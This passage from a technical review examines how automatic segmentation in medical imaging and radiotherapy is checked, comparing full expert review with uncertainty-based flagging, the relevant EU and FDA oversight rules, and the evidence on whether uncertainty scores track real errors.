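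Over 10 months, 22 radiation oncologists used the software for 166 patients. The attending physician reviewed every outline, as they would one drawn by a doctor in training. The physicians left 49.8% of the outlines unedited, including 69% of the eyes but only 31% of the brainstems. Most edits were small, and 95% of the outlines had no change larger than about 2 mm.

Before the introduction, one oncologist had judged that 87% of outlines from 128 earlier patients needed no edits. The difference from 49.8% may partly reflect personal habits, because that oncologist had drawn or approved the outlines on which the software was based. When five doctors from other hospitals rated outlines from 10 of these patients, they disagreed with the first oncologist about whether an outline needed major edits in 7% of their ratings. McCarroll and colleagues did not record why doctors made edits in the clinic,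 so some edits may not reflect software errors, and doctors may have left some outlines unedited without looking at them closely.

Hoque and colleagues tested a commercial program, Limbus Contour, on scans from 40 past patients, and an oncologist reviewed all the outlines. The thyroid results show why an advocate of full review would include even structures that the program usually outlines well. The 20 automatic thyroid outlines had a median Dice score of 0.99 against the corrected versions, a mean of 0.94 and a minimum of 0, which is consistent with 19 nearly perfect outlines and one complete miss. For the brainstem, the median was 1.00 and the minimum 0.10.

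The team also compared treatment plans based on the reviewed outlines with plans based on manual ones. They found few statistically significant differences in dose, but with so few patients this is weak evidence that the plans were equivalent. For example, the mean dose to the anal canal differed by 49% on average, yet this difference was not significant. They made no plans from unreviewed outlines, so the study does not show how much harm the review prevented.

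One of their results raises doubts about how thoroughly people review. The oncologists only slightly changed the automatic outlines of the brachial plexus, a bundle of nerves running from the neck to the arm (the mean Dice score between the versions before and after review was 0.92 to 0.93). Yet the reviewed outlines had a mean Dice score of only 0.11 to 0.13 against manual ones. Part of this gap probably comes from a labelling mistake. The median score was 0, and the outlines were typically 120 mm apart at their furthest point, which suggests that the comparison often matched the left side of the body with the right. But even the best score was only 0.39, so the reviewers accepted outlines very different from those an expert drew from scratch. They may have trusted the software too much, or the nerves may have been too hard to see, since the reviewers had only non-contrast CT scans and not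 the MRI scans they would normally consult.

Ma and colleagues sorted outlines by the work needed to make them usable. They trained a 3D U-Net to outline the main treatment target in cervical cancer and tested it on scans from 102 treatment sessions. Two senior oncologists then agreed on a category for each outline:

- **No correction** means that the outline is acceptable immediately.
- **Minor correction** means local changes to the boundary.
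- **Major correction** means substantial editing on several slices, fixing a clinically important miss, or redrawing all or nearly all of the outline.

Of the 102 outlines, 91 needed minor correction or none, and 11 (about one in nine) needed major correction. In a separate comparison on 20 scans, two doctors working independently had a mean Dice score of 0.80 with each other, and the network scored 0.81 and 0.80 against them. A network's average accuracy can therefore match the agreement between experts even when some of its outlines need major correction.

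Suppose a department reviewed only the most uncertain 20% of these 102 outlines and caught about 80% of the major errors, roughly what Hémon and colleagues' uncertainty score achieved for CT and MRI structures. It would miss about two major errors. Finding them by reviewing the other 82 cases would take up to 4.4 hours at 3.2 minutes each, or about two hours of a doctor's time per error. That seems a reasonable use of time when the error concerns where to aim radiation. However, the 102 outlines came from a retrospective test at one hospital, and many of the scans came from the same patients, so the rate of major corrections is uncertain.

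### Professional guidance and the law

Professional guidelines give reviewers a standard to check against. Ma and colleagues' reference outlines followed a report by the International Commission on Radiation Units and Measurements and joint recommendations from brachytherapy societies on outlining the cervix on CT. Hoque and colleagues also note that international guidelines govern how doctors outline the target. These documents concern where the boundary should run, which is a separate matter from how often a doctor should check a computer's outline.

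In the European Union, the AI Act sets a duty of human oversight for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

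- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse any output
- stop the system.

Article 14 does not require a doctor to review every outline. It requires people to verify individual results only for matches from remote biometric identification, which at least two people must confirm, with some exceptions. It doesn't mention uncertainty scores, so a developer could use one to help doctors notice malfunctions or choose another method. The article leaves open whether reviewing only flagged cases is enough oversight for a radiotherapy plan.

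The oversight duty does not yet apply to medical devices. According to the European Parliament, the obligations for high-risk AI covered by EU product-safety legislation, which includes medical device law, begin on 2 August 2028. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which set this date, also allows the Commission to limit AI Act requirements where product law gives equivalent protection. The duty could therefore change for segmentation software before it takes effect.

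It is also unclear how an inspector would test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments. For segmentation, a checklist might confirm that doctors can edit an outline, while an experiment might insert wrong outlines and count how many the doctors catch. Another difficulty is that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the companies that provide a system and the organisations that use it, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. A company can warn doctors about overreliance, but the hospital decides how many outlines they must check in an hour.

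The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software. Its main document on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is a draft that recommends what companies should submit when they seek permission to sell a device. The FDA labels the draft non-binding and not for implementation. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

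The draft recommends that companies explain how automated the device is meant to be. If a person makes the final decision, it may be appropriate to test the person and the software together, for instance by comparing doctors' results with and without the software. The amount of review depends on the product's intended use and the evidence for it, and the recommendations on labelling and validation do not include having a doctor check every output.

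In its draft guidance, the FDA asks for confidence intervals around all performance estimates in the labelling. It also asks companies to describe the statistical confidence of predictions in the public summary, "as applicable". A company could follow this advice without showing doctors an uncertainty score for each patient. In the draft, the coefficient of variation measures how much a device's output varies across repeated measurements of the same patient. The FDA does not propose a cut-off there for sending cases to an expert.

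In its draft, the FDA warns that software that discards "low-quality" scans may be discarding the difficult ones, which makes its accuracy on the rest look better. The FDA recommends examining the discarded scans and recalculating accuracy as if the software had failed on all of them. A company that reports accuracy only for unflagged outlines should do the same for the flagged ones.

Neither Article 14 nor the FDA draft settles whether an expert should review every case. In radiotherapy, the argument for full review is that the doctor is clinically responsible, a wrong dose is dangerous, and review does not take long.

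### Large studies, routine measurements and tired reviewers

These reasons are weaker outside radiotherapy. Suppose a research project has 100,000 scans. An expert who spent one minute checking one organ in each scan would need about 1,670 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. If the software outlines 126 structures, as Hémon and colleagues' model does, checking each structure for ten seconds would take 35,000 hours, or about 20 years. The project would have to review a selection or not use the outlines at all. A few errors may also have little effect on an average over thousands of people, unless they are concentrated in one group of patients.

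Routine measurements are an intermediate case. A hospital might want to measure muscle area on every abdominal CT it takes for other reasons. Checking one slice per scan could take an expert 15 seconds, or about 210 hours a year for 50,000 scans. The review may be worthwhile if doctors use the results to treat patients, but it is hard to justify for a measurement that nobody requested.

Hoque and colleagues suggest a compromise in which software outlines the structures it handles consistently well and doctors concentrate on the others. This would save time, but it works only if the software handles those structures well in every patient. A department that stopped checking thyroids because their median Dice score was 0.99 would have missed the one that scored zero.

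Another objection is that reviewers may miss errors even when they check every case. A doctor who has just approved 50 good outlines may look less carefully at the next one. None of the three clinical studies measured how many errors the reviewers missed, so the size of this problem in practice is unclear.

Reviewing only flagged cases can catch more serious errors than reviewing every case if doctors miss fewer errors when they have less to review. Suppose doctors catch 70% of serious errors when they review everything, but 95% of those in the flagged cases when they review only that small number. If the flags cover 80% of the serious errors, reviewing only flagged cases catches 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%, slightly more than full review. If doctors reviewing everything caught 90%, full review would clearly be better.

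A department could also review every case and give extra attention to the flagged ones. With the first set of figures, this would catch 76% of all errors through the flags and another 0.20 × 0.70 = 14% among the unflagged cases, for a total of 90%. Doctors might be less careful when a case has no flag, but even if they caught only 35% of the errors in those cases, the total would be 83%, higher than under either policy alone.

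## What should count as a high error

Whether a flag is correct depends on how failure is defined, and researchers define it in several ways. Some set a minimum Dice score or a maximum distance between two outlines. Others limit the error in a volume or radiation dose calculated from the outline, or ask an expert whether the outline is acceptable. Researchers who train a checker or calibrate a threshold usually choose Dice, because they need a numerical measure of error for many masks. Departments that review every case rely on the doctor's judgment.

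Dice is by far the most common measure. *A Review of the Metrics Used to Assess Auto-Contouring Systems in Radiotherapy* covered 117 studies from 2021. Of these, 113 reported Dice scores, 27 reported effects on dose, and 22 reported qualitative assessments such as expert ratings.

### Overlap and distance

A fixed Dice limit is much stricter for small structures than for large ones. If a model outlines a cube-shaped structure one voxel too small on every side, the Dice score drops more for a small cube than for a large one, because the missing layer is a larger share of its volume.

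| True side length | True volume | Model's volume | Volume error | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mm | 216 mm³ | 64 mm³ | 70% | 0.46 |
| 20 mm | 8,000 mm³ | 5,832 mm³ | 27% | 0.84 |
| 60 mm | 216,000 mm³ | 195,112 mm³ | 10% | 0.95 |

The boundary is off by 1 mm in every case, but only the smallest structure fails a Dice limit of 0.7. A small structure has more surface for its volume, so a boundary error affects a larger share of its voxels. For a large cube with sides of *s* voxels, this error gives a Dice score of about 1 − 3/*s*. The limit is lenient for the largest cube, which would pass even with its outline 5 mm too far in on every side.

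Real organs show the same effect. In *Cross‐anatomical evaluation of a deep‐learning auto‐contouring system*, the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross, had a low Dice score but acceptable surface distances. Correcting a small organ also tends to take little work, as *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software* points out.

A surface-distance limit treats the three cubes more evenly. One version, surface Dice or normalized surface distance, measures the share of the two surfaces that lies within a chosen tolerance of each other. With a tolerance of 2 mm, all three cubes get a perfect score. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two annotators differ only slightly at the border of a small structure. Their Dice score is 0.7, but a tolerance of one pixel allows for the difference.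 However, the paper also shows that surface measures can give a perfect score to a mask with a large hole in the middle.

Some studies therefore use both kinds of limit. *Deep Learning-Based CT Segmentation of a Non-radiopaque Hydrogel Rectal Spacer* specified in advance that an acceptable outline must have a Dice score of at least 0.75 and a mean surface distance of at most 2 mm.

### Area, volume and dose

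If a hospital needs only a measurement, it can define failure by the error in that measurement, such as a muscle area off by more than 2.5%. The uncertainty score should then describe the same measurement. Eaton-Rosen, Bragman and colleagues (2018), in *Towards safe deep learning*, tried this for brain tumour volume. Twenty dropout runs gave such similar volumes for each patient that the range was too narrow to serve as a confidence interval.

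Eaton-Rosen and colleagues got wider volume intervals by treating all voxels as if they erred in the same direction. They ran the network 200 times, took a low and a high percentile of the predicted probability at every voxel, and summed each across voxels to get a low and a high volume. They then used separate patients to adjust the intervals so that they contained the true volume about as often as intended.

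In radiotherapy, the dose to an organ depends on where an outline is wrong as well as how wrong it is. *Analyzing the Relationship between Dose and Geometric Agreement Metrics for Auto-Contouring* (Marquez, Wooten and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic outlines with staff-edited versions for 287 head and neck patients. The study calculated the dose each version would receive under the plan actually used. A difference of at least 2 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose) counted as meaningful, because it is roughly the dose of one treatment session.

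Only 229 of the 4,995 pairs of outlines reached this limit, and 60 of those had a Dice score above 0.90. In one patient, the two brain outlines had a Dice score of 0.99, but their maximum doses differed by 8 Gy because the automatic outline extended into a high-dose region. In another, two outlines of the cochlea, part of the inner ear, had a Dice score of 0.61, but their doses differed by 0.31 Gy because both lay entirely in a low-dose region.

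Distance from the treatment target was initially a better warning sign than Dice. Of the 229 outlines with a meaningful dose difference, 97% were within 2.5 cm of the target, but this share was only 60% in 91 patients from other hospitals. The study probably understates how often dose errors occur, because staff started from the automatic outlines and left more than half of them unchanged.

An earlier study, *clinically oriented contour evaluation using dosimetric indices*, found that geometry correlated too weakly and inconsistently with dose to set any geometric limit for clinical acceptability.

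Poel, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *A dual-layer quality assurance approach leveraging dose prediction for efficient review*, built a flagging system based on dose. They altered organ outlines from 30 brain tumour patients and recalculated the treatment plans to see how the doses changed. Under their combined limits on geometry and dose, 180 of 507 outlines needed review. Their system compares each outline with one from an independent network and predicts how the dose would change if the outline were larger or smaller. It flagged 173 of the 180 (96%), along with 144 outlines that didn't need review. They add that there is no consensus on how large a change is acceptable, beyond the established dose limits for each organ.

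### An expert's verdict

Asking a doctor whether an outline is usable avoids having to choose a numerical cutoff. *The illusory correlation between geometrical similarity and physician satisfaction in heart auto‐segmentation* (Lee, Heo and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that outline the heart for breast cancer radiotherapy. One came with the software, and the other had trained on 50 patients from the local hospital. Their mean Dice scores on 30 test patients were almost identical, at 0.948 and 0.954. Two oncologists and a medical physicist judged whether each outline was usable without editing. They did not know which model had drawn it.

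| Reviewer | Accepted from the supplied model | Accepted from the locally trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Oncologist 1 | 1 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Oncologist 2 | 1 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Physicist | 4 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The oncologists' acceptance of an outline depended most on the top and bottom of the heart and on the superior vena cava, a large vein. A few wrong slices at either end barely change the Dice score of such a large organ, which probably explains why the scores did not reflect the difference. Counting rejected outlines as failures would give a far higher failure rate than using a Dice limit of 0.7. The rate would also depend on the reviewer, since the first oncologist rejected 6 of the local model's outlines and the second rejected 13.

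Reviewers may agree more on a less demanding question. In *Deep Learning Enables Prostate MRI Segmentation*, two readers graded more than 3,000 masks as unacceptable, acceptable or excellent, and gave the same grade to 95.8% of them. Most of that agreement was on excellent masks. Of the 70 masks that at least one reader graded unacceptable, both readers rejected only 47.

Experts sometimes prefer the software's mask to the reference mask. Kofler, Ezhov and colleagues (2021), in *Are we using appropriate segmentation metrics?*, asked 15 radiologists to rate brain tumour masks from one to six stars. The expert-made reference masks averaged 4.47 stars, compared with 4.71 for the best single program and 4.79 for a combination of seven. Dice and the other measures correlated only weakly to moderately with the ratings. The radiologists saw only slices through the centre of each tumour, so they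 could not judge the whole 3D mask. Still, the results suggest that a low Dice score can mean the reference mask is worse than the software's.

### Limits based on human disagreement

Two experts who outline the same structure rarely produce identical masks, so it seems unreasonable to expect software to agree with an expert more closely than another expert would. Many researchers therefore set the threshold for a high error at the average agreement between experts, known as interobserver agreement. Many expert outlines also fall below this threshold because it is an average.

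The limit also depends on the measure. In *GLOW-FDG* (2026), two radiation oncologists outlined melanoma that had spread through the body. The median Dice score between their outlines was only 0.53 per patient. Their measurements of total tumour burden typically differed by a third, yet had an intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement, of 0.95. This correlation can be high despite such differences if some patients have far more cancer than others. An acceptable error for ranking patients by tumour burden could therefore be much too large for tracking one patient's response to treatment.

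In 2023, a team at the Mayo Clinic used interobserver agreement to decide which kidney tumour outlines needed review. They trained one nnU-Net on MRI scans and another on CT scans, with 300 scans for each, and kept 50 of each type for testing. For each scan, they compared the masks from the five cross-validation networks in pairs, which gave ten Dice scores, and summarised these by their mean, median, lowest or highest value. They flagged the scan if this value was below the limit set by interobserver agreement.

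The limits came from published studies. For MRI, the team averaged two values, 0.87 and 0.78, to get 0.825. Both values came from 17 patients with Wilms tumour (a childhood kidney cancer), scanned before and after chemotherapy. For CT, the team combined values of 0.91 to 0.93 from one study with 0.87 from another, which also included liver and lung tumours, and used 0.90.

They also tested the CT model on 300 scans from KiTS21, a public collection. Those scans were all taken in one phase after contrast dye was injected, whereas the training scans came from several phases or had no contrast. The tumours were also smaller, with a median volume of 67 ml compared with 213 ml. The table shows the number of flagged scans, with the mean Dice scores of flagged and accepted scans in brackets.

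| Value compared with the limit | MRI, 50 scans | CT, 50 scans | Outside CT, 300 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest of the ten | 4 (0.00 / 0.82) | 4 (0.32 / 0.89) | 74 (0.16 / 0.85) |
| Median | 8 (0.28 / 0.85) | 8 (0.52 / 0.91) | 122 (0.37 / 0.89) |
| Mean | 17 (0.53 / 0.87) | 9 (0.57 / 0.91) | 130 (0.41 / 0.89) |
| Lowest of the ten | 20 (0.57 / 0.87) | 12 (0.61 / 0.92) | 162 (0.49 / 0.91) |

Without flagging, the mean Dice scores were 0.76 for MRI, 0.85 for CT and 0.67 for the outside scans. The median rule worked well on the outside scans, accepting 178 of them with a mean Dice score of 0.89, close to the human limit. Using the lowest score instead would have flagged 40 more scans, but by the table's figures their masks averaged about 0.86, so most of the extra review would probably have gone to fairly good masks. On MRI, the highest-score rule flagged four scans, and their masks were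 all complete misses.

Agreement between networks is not fully comparable to agreement between doctors. Any two of the five networks share three quarters of their training scans, so they may agree more closely than two doctors would, even when both networks are wrong. The Mayo team acknowledged that its limits came from quite different patients and advised hospitals to measure interobserver agreement on their own task.

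### A separate limit for each image

A single interobserver limit doesn't account for differences in difficulty between images. *Difficulty Estimation for Image-Specific Medical Image Segmentation Quality Control* (Fournel, Bartoli and colleagues, 2025) predicts a limit for each image instead. The study used 7,740 CT slices showing lung damage from Covid-19. Three radiologists outlined the damage, and one of them outlined it again two weeks later. Each slice's limit was the average Dice score of the other three outlines against that radiologist's first outline. These limits averaged 0.68, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

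To predict the limit for a new slice, the software runs two U-Nets, averages their outputs to get a mask, and uses the difference between the outputs as an uncertainty map. One model then predicts the limit from measured features of the mask and map, such as texture and shape. A second model, a neural network, predicts it directly from the scan, mask and map. Averaging the two predictions gave a mean error of 5.6 percentage points, compared with 10.0 for a fixed limit of 0.68. Little of this improvement came from the uncertainty map, which reduced each model's error by only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

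Fournel and colleagues also looked for the causes of disagreement. Fragmented texture (a correlation of −0.57 with agreement) and a long perimeter relative to area (−0.56) mattered most. Image quality mattered less (−0.25 at most), and the position of the damage in the lung hardly mattered. The perimeter result may partly reflect how Dice is calculated because, as with the small cube, the same one-pixel disagreement lowers Dice more when a structure has a lot of boundary for its size.

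The choice of limit can change whether a mask passes. In one difficult case, the radiologists' agreement was only 0.56 and the software predicted a limit of 0.60. A mask with a Dice score of 0.62 would fail the fixed limit but pass the predicted one.

In a simulation, the predicted limits accepted 88% of good masks and rejected 87% of bad ones, compared with 76% and 74% for the fixed limit. But Fournel and colleagues drew the masks' Dice scores at random, regardless of how difficult each slice was. A real model would probably do worse on difficult slices, and a hospital would also have to estimate the Dice scores, so the benefit in practice is unknown.

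### Weighting errors by their clinical effect

In *Automated error localisation and correction techniques for deep-learning-based segmentation*, Ruckli, Roesler and colleagues (2026) ranked regions of a mask partly by how much an error there would change the clinical measurement. They used nnU-Net to outline the cartilage and the labrum, a rim of tissue around the socket, in 100 MRI scans of the hip. Surgeons use measurements such as cartilage volume and thickness to plan treatment.

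The software divides each scan into supervoxels, which are small 3D clusters of neighbouring voxels with similar brightness. It averages the five networks' uncertainty over each supervoxel, then adds the supervoxel to the mask or removes it and recalculates every measurement. A supervoxel's risk score is

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), with *z* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*o* + *β*₂*u* + *β*₃*m*₁ + *β*₄*m*₂ + …

where *u* is its average uncertainty, *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on are the relative changes in the measurements, and *o* is 1 if it belongs to another structure and 0 otherwise. Ruckli and colleagues fitted the weights *β* on 15 scans. A region with high uncertainty but little effect on any measurement should therefore get a lower priority.

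When counting failures, they ignored differences from the expert's mask within 0.5 mm of the predicted outline, which they presumed to be within the range of human disagreement. They then removed any very thin errors that remained. On the 15 scans, this raised the mean Dice score for the labrum from 0.80 to 0.92 without any change to the model.

For test scans with below-average Dice scores, the mean error across all measurements was 8.0%. Correcting the 10 riskiest supervoxels reduced it to 5.9%, and correcting 50 reduced it to 2.3%. These simulated corrections copied the expert's labels, so they don't show how long a person would take or what mistakes they would make.

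Most of the benefit came from uncertainty alone. Including the clinical effect reduced the error faster over the first 10 corrections but made little difference after that, and multiplying uncertainty by clinical effect did not help. One possible reason is that Ruckli and colleagues fitted the weights to predict segmentation failures, not errors in the measurements. Fitting them to predict those errors would better test whether including the clinical effect helps.

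### Ambiguous images

Ruckli and colleagues also found that the network's confidence matched its accuracy well when every difference from the expert's mask counted as an error. The match was much worse when only the larger failures counted, because the network was uncertain about many border voxels that were no longer considered errors. This supports a common objection to uncertainty-based flagging, that high uncertainty may mark a border on which experts would also disagree rather than a mistake.

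In *Navigating Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, Zepf, Frellsen and Feragen (2024) call segmentation uncertainty a "catch-all term" for several estimation problems. A rule that flags every uncertain mask may therefore mix model errors with cases that have no single correct outline.

Czolbe, Arnavaz and colleagues (2021) tested both possibilities in *Is segmentation uncertainty useful?*, using 2,594 photographs of skin lesions, each with one expert mask, and 1,018 lung CT scans, each examined by four radiologists. The lung scans were highly ambiguous. In patches where at least one radiologist had marked a lesion, on average half of the annotations were blank.

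They compared an ordinary U-Net, an ensemble of four U-Nets, Monte Carlo dropout and a probabilistic U-Net, which learns to produce a range of masks like those different annotators would draw. They measured uncertainty as each pixel's predictive entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, using 16 samples for every model except the ordinary U-Net.

All four models were significantly more uncertain where they were wrong, although the relationship was weaker for dropout on the skin images. The ordinary U-Net was about as good as the others at indicating errors. Uncertainty also rose with ambiguity. On the lung scans, median uncertainty was below 0.1 where all the radiologists agreed, above 0.7 where they were evenly split, and nearly as high where they split three to one.

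The lung results count against the strongest form of the objection, that uncertainty marks only ambiguity. Czolbe and colleagues excluded pixels on which the radiologists disagreed, and uncertainty was still significantly related to error. However, uncertainty was also very high for lung lesion pixels that the models labelled correctly, so flags based on uncertainty would include many false alarms.

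Ambiguity caused more trouble when Czolbe and colleagues used uncertainty to choose training images, a technique called active learning. They started with 50 images and added the 25 most uncertain ones in each of 10 rounds. Adding random images reduced the test error faster. On the lung scans, the radiologists often disagreed about the most uncertain images, so the model learned little from the conflicting labels. The selection also favoured large lesions, because it added up the uncertainty of all pixels.

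An image that is useless for training may still be worth an expert's review. Czolbe and colleagues concluded that uncertainty helps doctors find and carefully examine areas that may be ambiguous or wrong. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) makes a similar case for radiotherapy targets, which doctors often have to infer because the scan does not show their edges. A single mask can hide this ambiguity and bias the doctor who reviews it.

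This reply is convincing when the expert can add information. If two of four radiologists see no lesion, a doctor with access to earlier scans may be able to settle the question, and the answer affects treatment. The reply is weaker for a blurred muscle border, where the expert may only replace one reasonable outline with another. A test of a flagging rule can measure how often each happens only if it has masks from at least two experts for every scan.

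## Whether variance, entropy and coefficient of variation track real errors

A department can use uncertainty to highlight voxels for a doctor to check within a scan, or to flag whole scans for review. Highlighting works only if uncertain voxels tend to be mislabeled, and flagging only if uncertain scans tend to be badly segmented. Many studies test one of these relationships and draw conclusions about the other.

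An uncertainty score can locate errors within a scan but fail to identify which scans need review, or the reverse. Suppose a network is uncertain along every border, whether the border is right or wrong, but the uncertain strip is wider in poorly segmented scans. Its map is a poor guide to the errors, but the width of the strip identifies the scans to review. Another network might give every wrong voxel in a scan a higher uncertainty than every correct one, yet have the same average uncertainty in well and poorly segmented scans. A doctor could use its maps to find errors but could not use the average to choose which scans to review.

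### Locating errors and finding bad scans

Jungo, Balsiger and Reyes (2020) tested both uses on the same scans in *Analyzing the Quality and Challenges of Uncertainty Estimations for Brain Tumor Segmentation*. They trained U-Nets on MRI scans of 100 patients, tested them on 160 others, and compared 12 ways of estimating uncertainty, including a single run, several forms of Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of ten networks.

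The Dice overlap between the voxels above an uncertainty threshold and the wrongly segmented voxels measures how well uncertainty locates errors. Even with the threshold that worked best on separate validation scans, the overlap was only 0.39 to 0.44 for 11 of the 12 methods tested. If the two sets were the same size, an overlap of 0.42 would mean that 58% of the voxels above the threshold were segmented correctly and that 58% of the errors were not above it. The twelfth method, in which the network predicts the noise in its own output, had almost no overlap.

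For whole scans, how well uncertainty identified failed segmentations depended on how Jungo and colleagues turned the map into one number. They defined failure as a Dice score below the average agreement between experts. Averaging the uncertainty over all voxels was little better than guessing, and for the enhancing tumour (the part that lights up after contrast injection) it was worse, with an AUROC below 0.5. They then trained a random forest to predict the Dice score from 102 features of each map, such as the shape and texture of the uncertain region. This separated failures from successes much better.

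One of the two most useful features was how round the uncertain region was. A good segmentation usually has a thin rim of uncertainty around it, with a large surface area for its volume, while a thick clump suggests a larger problem. The uncertainty map therefore contained useful information that was lost when its values were averaged. But the random forest needed expert masks for training, so this result supports using uncertainty as an input to a separate checker more than it supports using uncertainty alone.

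### Variance, pixel by pixel

*An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty-Error Correlation* seems to show clearly that variance tracks errors poorly. It used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 people with brain tumours, a fifth of them for testing, and ran a U-Net 50 times on each test slice with dropout on. It correlated the variance at each pixel with whether the pixel was wrong, both across the whole image and along the predicted tumour border. The ranges below cover four versions of the network, trained with different kinds of image augmentation.

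| | Whole image | Predicted border |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.30 to 0.38 | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.11 to 0.12 | −0.01 to 0.05 |

Pearson's coefficient measures how closely points follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for their ranks. The study concludes that variance is a poor guide to errors in both areas. That is convincing for the border but not for the whole image, because correlations with a rare yes-or-no outcome are low even when the ranking is good. If a share *e* of pixels is wrong and few pixels have exactly the same variance, then

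Spearman correlation = √(12*e*(1 − *e*)) × (AUROC − 0.5)

The study's figures for precision, recall and tumour size imply that about 0.6% of pixels were wrong. At that rate, the Spearman correlation would be only 0.13 even if every wrong pixel had a higher uncertainty score than every correct one. The observed 0.11 corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.92.

Errors are much more common along the border, so the maximum possible correlation is higher there. If a tenth of the border pixels were wrong, a perfect ranking would give a correlation of 0.52, but the observed values are close to zero. The variance therefore seems to identify the border, where most errors are, without showing which parts of the border are wrong. A doctor who already knows to check borders would learn little from it.

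The study suggests that entropy or mutual information might do better, but it did not test them. It also computed correlations across pixels rather than scans, so it doesn't show whether a scan's average variance could be used to flag the scan for review.

### A high AUROC for voxels

The opposite mistake is to read too much into a high AUROC. *Confidence is Not Reliability* (Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues, 2026) compared two networks on MRI scans of 126 people with brain tumours, using 20 dropout runs per scan. Entropy identified wrong voxels with an AUROC of 0.977 for one network and 0.975 for the other.

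Even with figures this high, most highlighted voxels can be correct, because most voxels in a brain scan are easy background. Suppose a scan has 1,000,000 voxels and 10,000 of them are wrong. With an AUROC of about 0.975, a threshold might catch 92% of the wrong voxels while highlighting 8% of the correct ones. The doctor would then see 88,400 highlighted voxels, of which 9,200, or about one in ten, are wrong. The Pearson correlation between highlighting and error, each scored as yes or no, would be 0.29, about the same as the "weak" correlations for variance. The two studies may therefore disagree much less than their conclusions suggest.

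The AUROC also did not show a large difference between Wong and colleagues' two networks on the enhancing tumour, which doctors use to judge the response to treatment. The more accurate network had a mean Dice score of 0.918 there and an average entropy of 0.336, while the other had a mean Dice score of 0.714 and an average entropy of only 0.054. The less accurate network's entropy stayed close to zero even in patients whose Dice score for this region was below 0.6, so no reasonable entropy threshold would have flagged them.

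For whole scans, higher entropy from the more accurate network went with worse segmentations. When Wong and colleagues sorted patients by average entropy, the median Dice score for the whole tumour was 0.925 in the least uncertain quarter and 0.835 in the most uncertain quarter. Even so, at least half of the patients in the most uncertain quarter had fairly good masks.

### Variation in volume

The coefficient of variation (CV) of volume has produced some of the highest figures in this literature. In *Asymmetric Ensemble of Asymmetric U-Net Models for Brain Tumor Segmentation*, Rosas-Gonzalez, Birgui-Sekou and colleagues (2021) trained an ensemble of seven networks with two designs. For each of 125 patients, they calculated the CV of the networks' seven volumes, then fitted a curve to predict the error (1 − Dice) from it. The table shows how well the curve fits.

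| Region | Mean Dice | Standard deviation of Dice | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tumour | 0.902 | 0.066 | 0.49 |
| Tumour core | 0.815 | 0.161 | 0.71 |
| Enhancing tumour | 0.773 | 0.257 | 0.94 |

The curve was a second-order polynomial, which always fits at least as well as a straight line, so these values cannot be compared directly with squared correlations from other studies.

*R*² rises with the spread of the Dice scores, which could happen even if the CV were equally informative for all three regions. Suppose a score equals the true Dice plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its correlation with the true Dice is 0.89 if the Dice scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, but only 0.51 if their standard deviation is 0.03. A test set with many bad masks therefore raises the correlation without the score being any more accurate.

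The scoring rule for enhancing tumour could also inflate the *R*² of 0.94. About 11% of these patients had no enhancing tumour, and each of them gets a Dice score of 1 if the mask is empty and 0 if it contains even one voxel. If four of the seven networks mark a small tumour of the same size in such a patient and three mark nothing, the CV is 87% and the combined mask will probably score 0. A few patients like this could account for much of the high *R*². Flagging them would be correct, but the *R*² may be a poor measure of how well the CV tracks the smaller errors in other patients.

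This effect can be strong. In a made-up example, 98 scans have an average Dice score of 0.90 (standard deviation 0.03) and an average CV of 4% (standard deviation 1 percentage point), with no relation between the two. Adding two failed scans, each with a Dice score of 0.10 and a CV of 60%, gives a Pearson correlation of −0.96 across all 100 scans. The Spearman correlation is only −0.06, because it uses ranks, which ignore how far the two failures lie from the other scans.

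### CV, entropy and mutual information on the same patients

Comparing scores across studies is difficult because the patients, networks and definitions of failure differ. Sahlsten, Jaskari and colleagues (2024), in *Application of simultaneous uncertainty quantification and segmentation for oropharyngeal cancer use-case*, avoided this problem by testing eight scores on the same 67 patients. They trained networks to outline throat tumours on combined PET and CT scans of 224 patients from a public collection. The test patients came from a different source, a cancer centre in Texas.

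The scores came from two ensembles of five networks each. One used a single prediction per network, and the other used 60 dropout runs per network, or 300 predictions per scan. The correlation between low coefficient of variation (CV) and high Dice was 0.72 for both, so the extra 295 predictions did not improve it.

Sahlsten and colleagues calculated entropy, expected entropy and mutual information in two ways, over the whole scan and as an average over the voxels labelled as tumour. They also introduced Dice risk, a score calculated by drawing random masks from the averaged probabilities and measuring how well they overlap with the final mask.

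Sahlsten and colleagues then set a threshold for each uncertainty score. They used cross-validation on the training patients to find the uncertainty that corresponded to a Dice score of 0.61, the average agreement between experts for this tumour. Twelve of the 67 test patients had a Dice score below 0.61. The table gives the results with 300 predictions per scan. Its counts are calculated from the reported percentages, and a positive correlation means that masks with lower uncertainty tended to be better.

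| Score | Correlation of certainty with Dice | Patients flagged | Failures caught, out of 12 | Failures caught by random flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV of volume | 0.72 | 5 | 4 | 0.9 |
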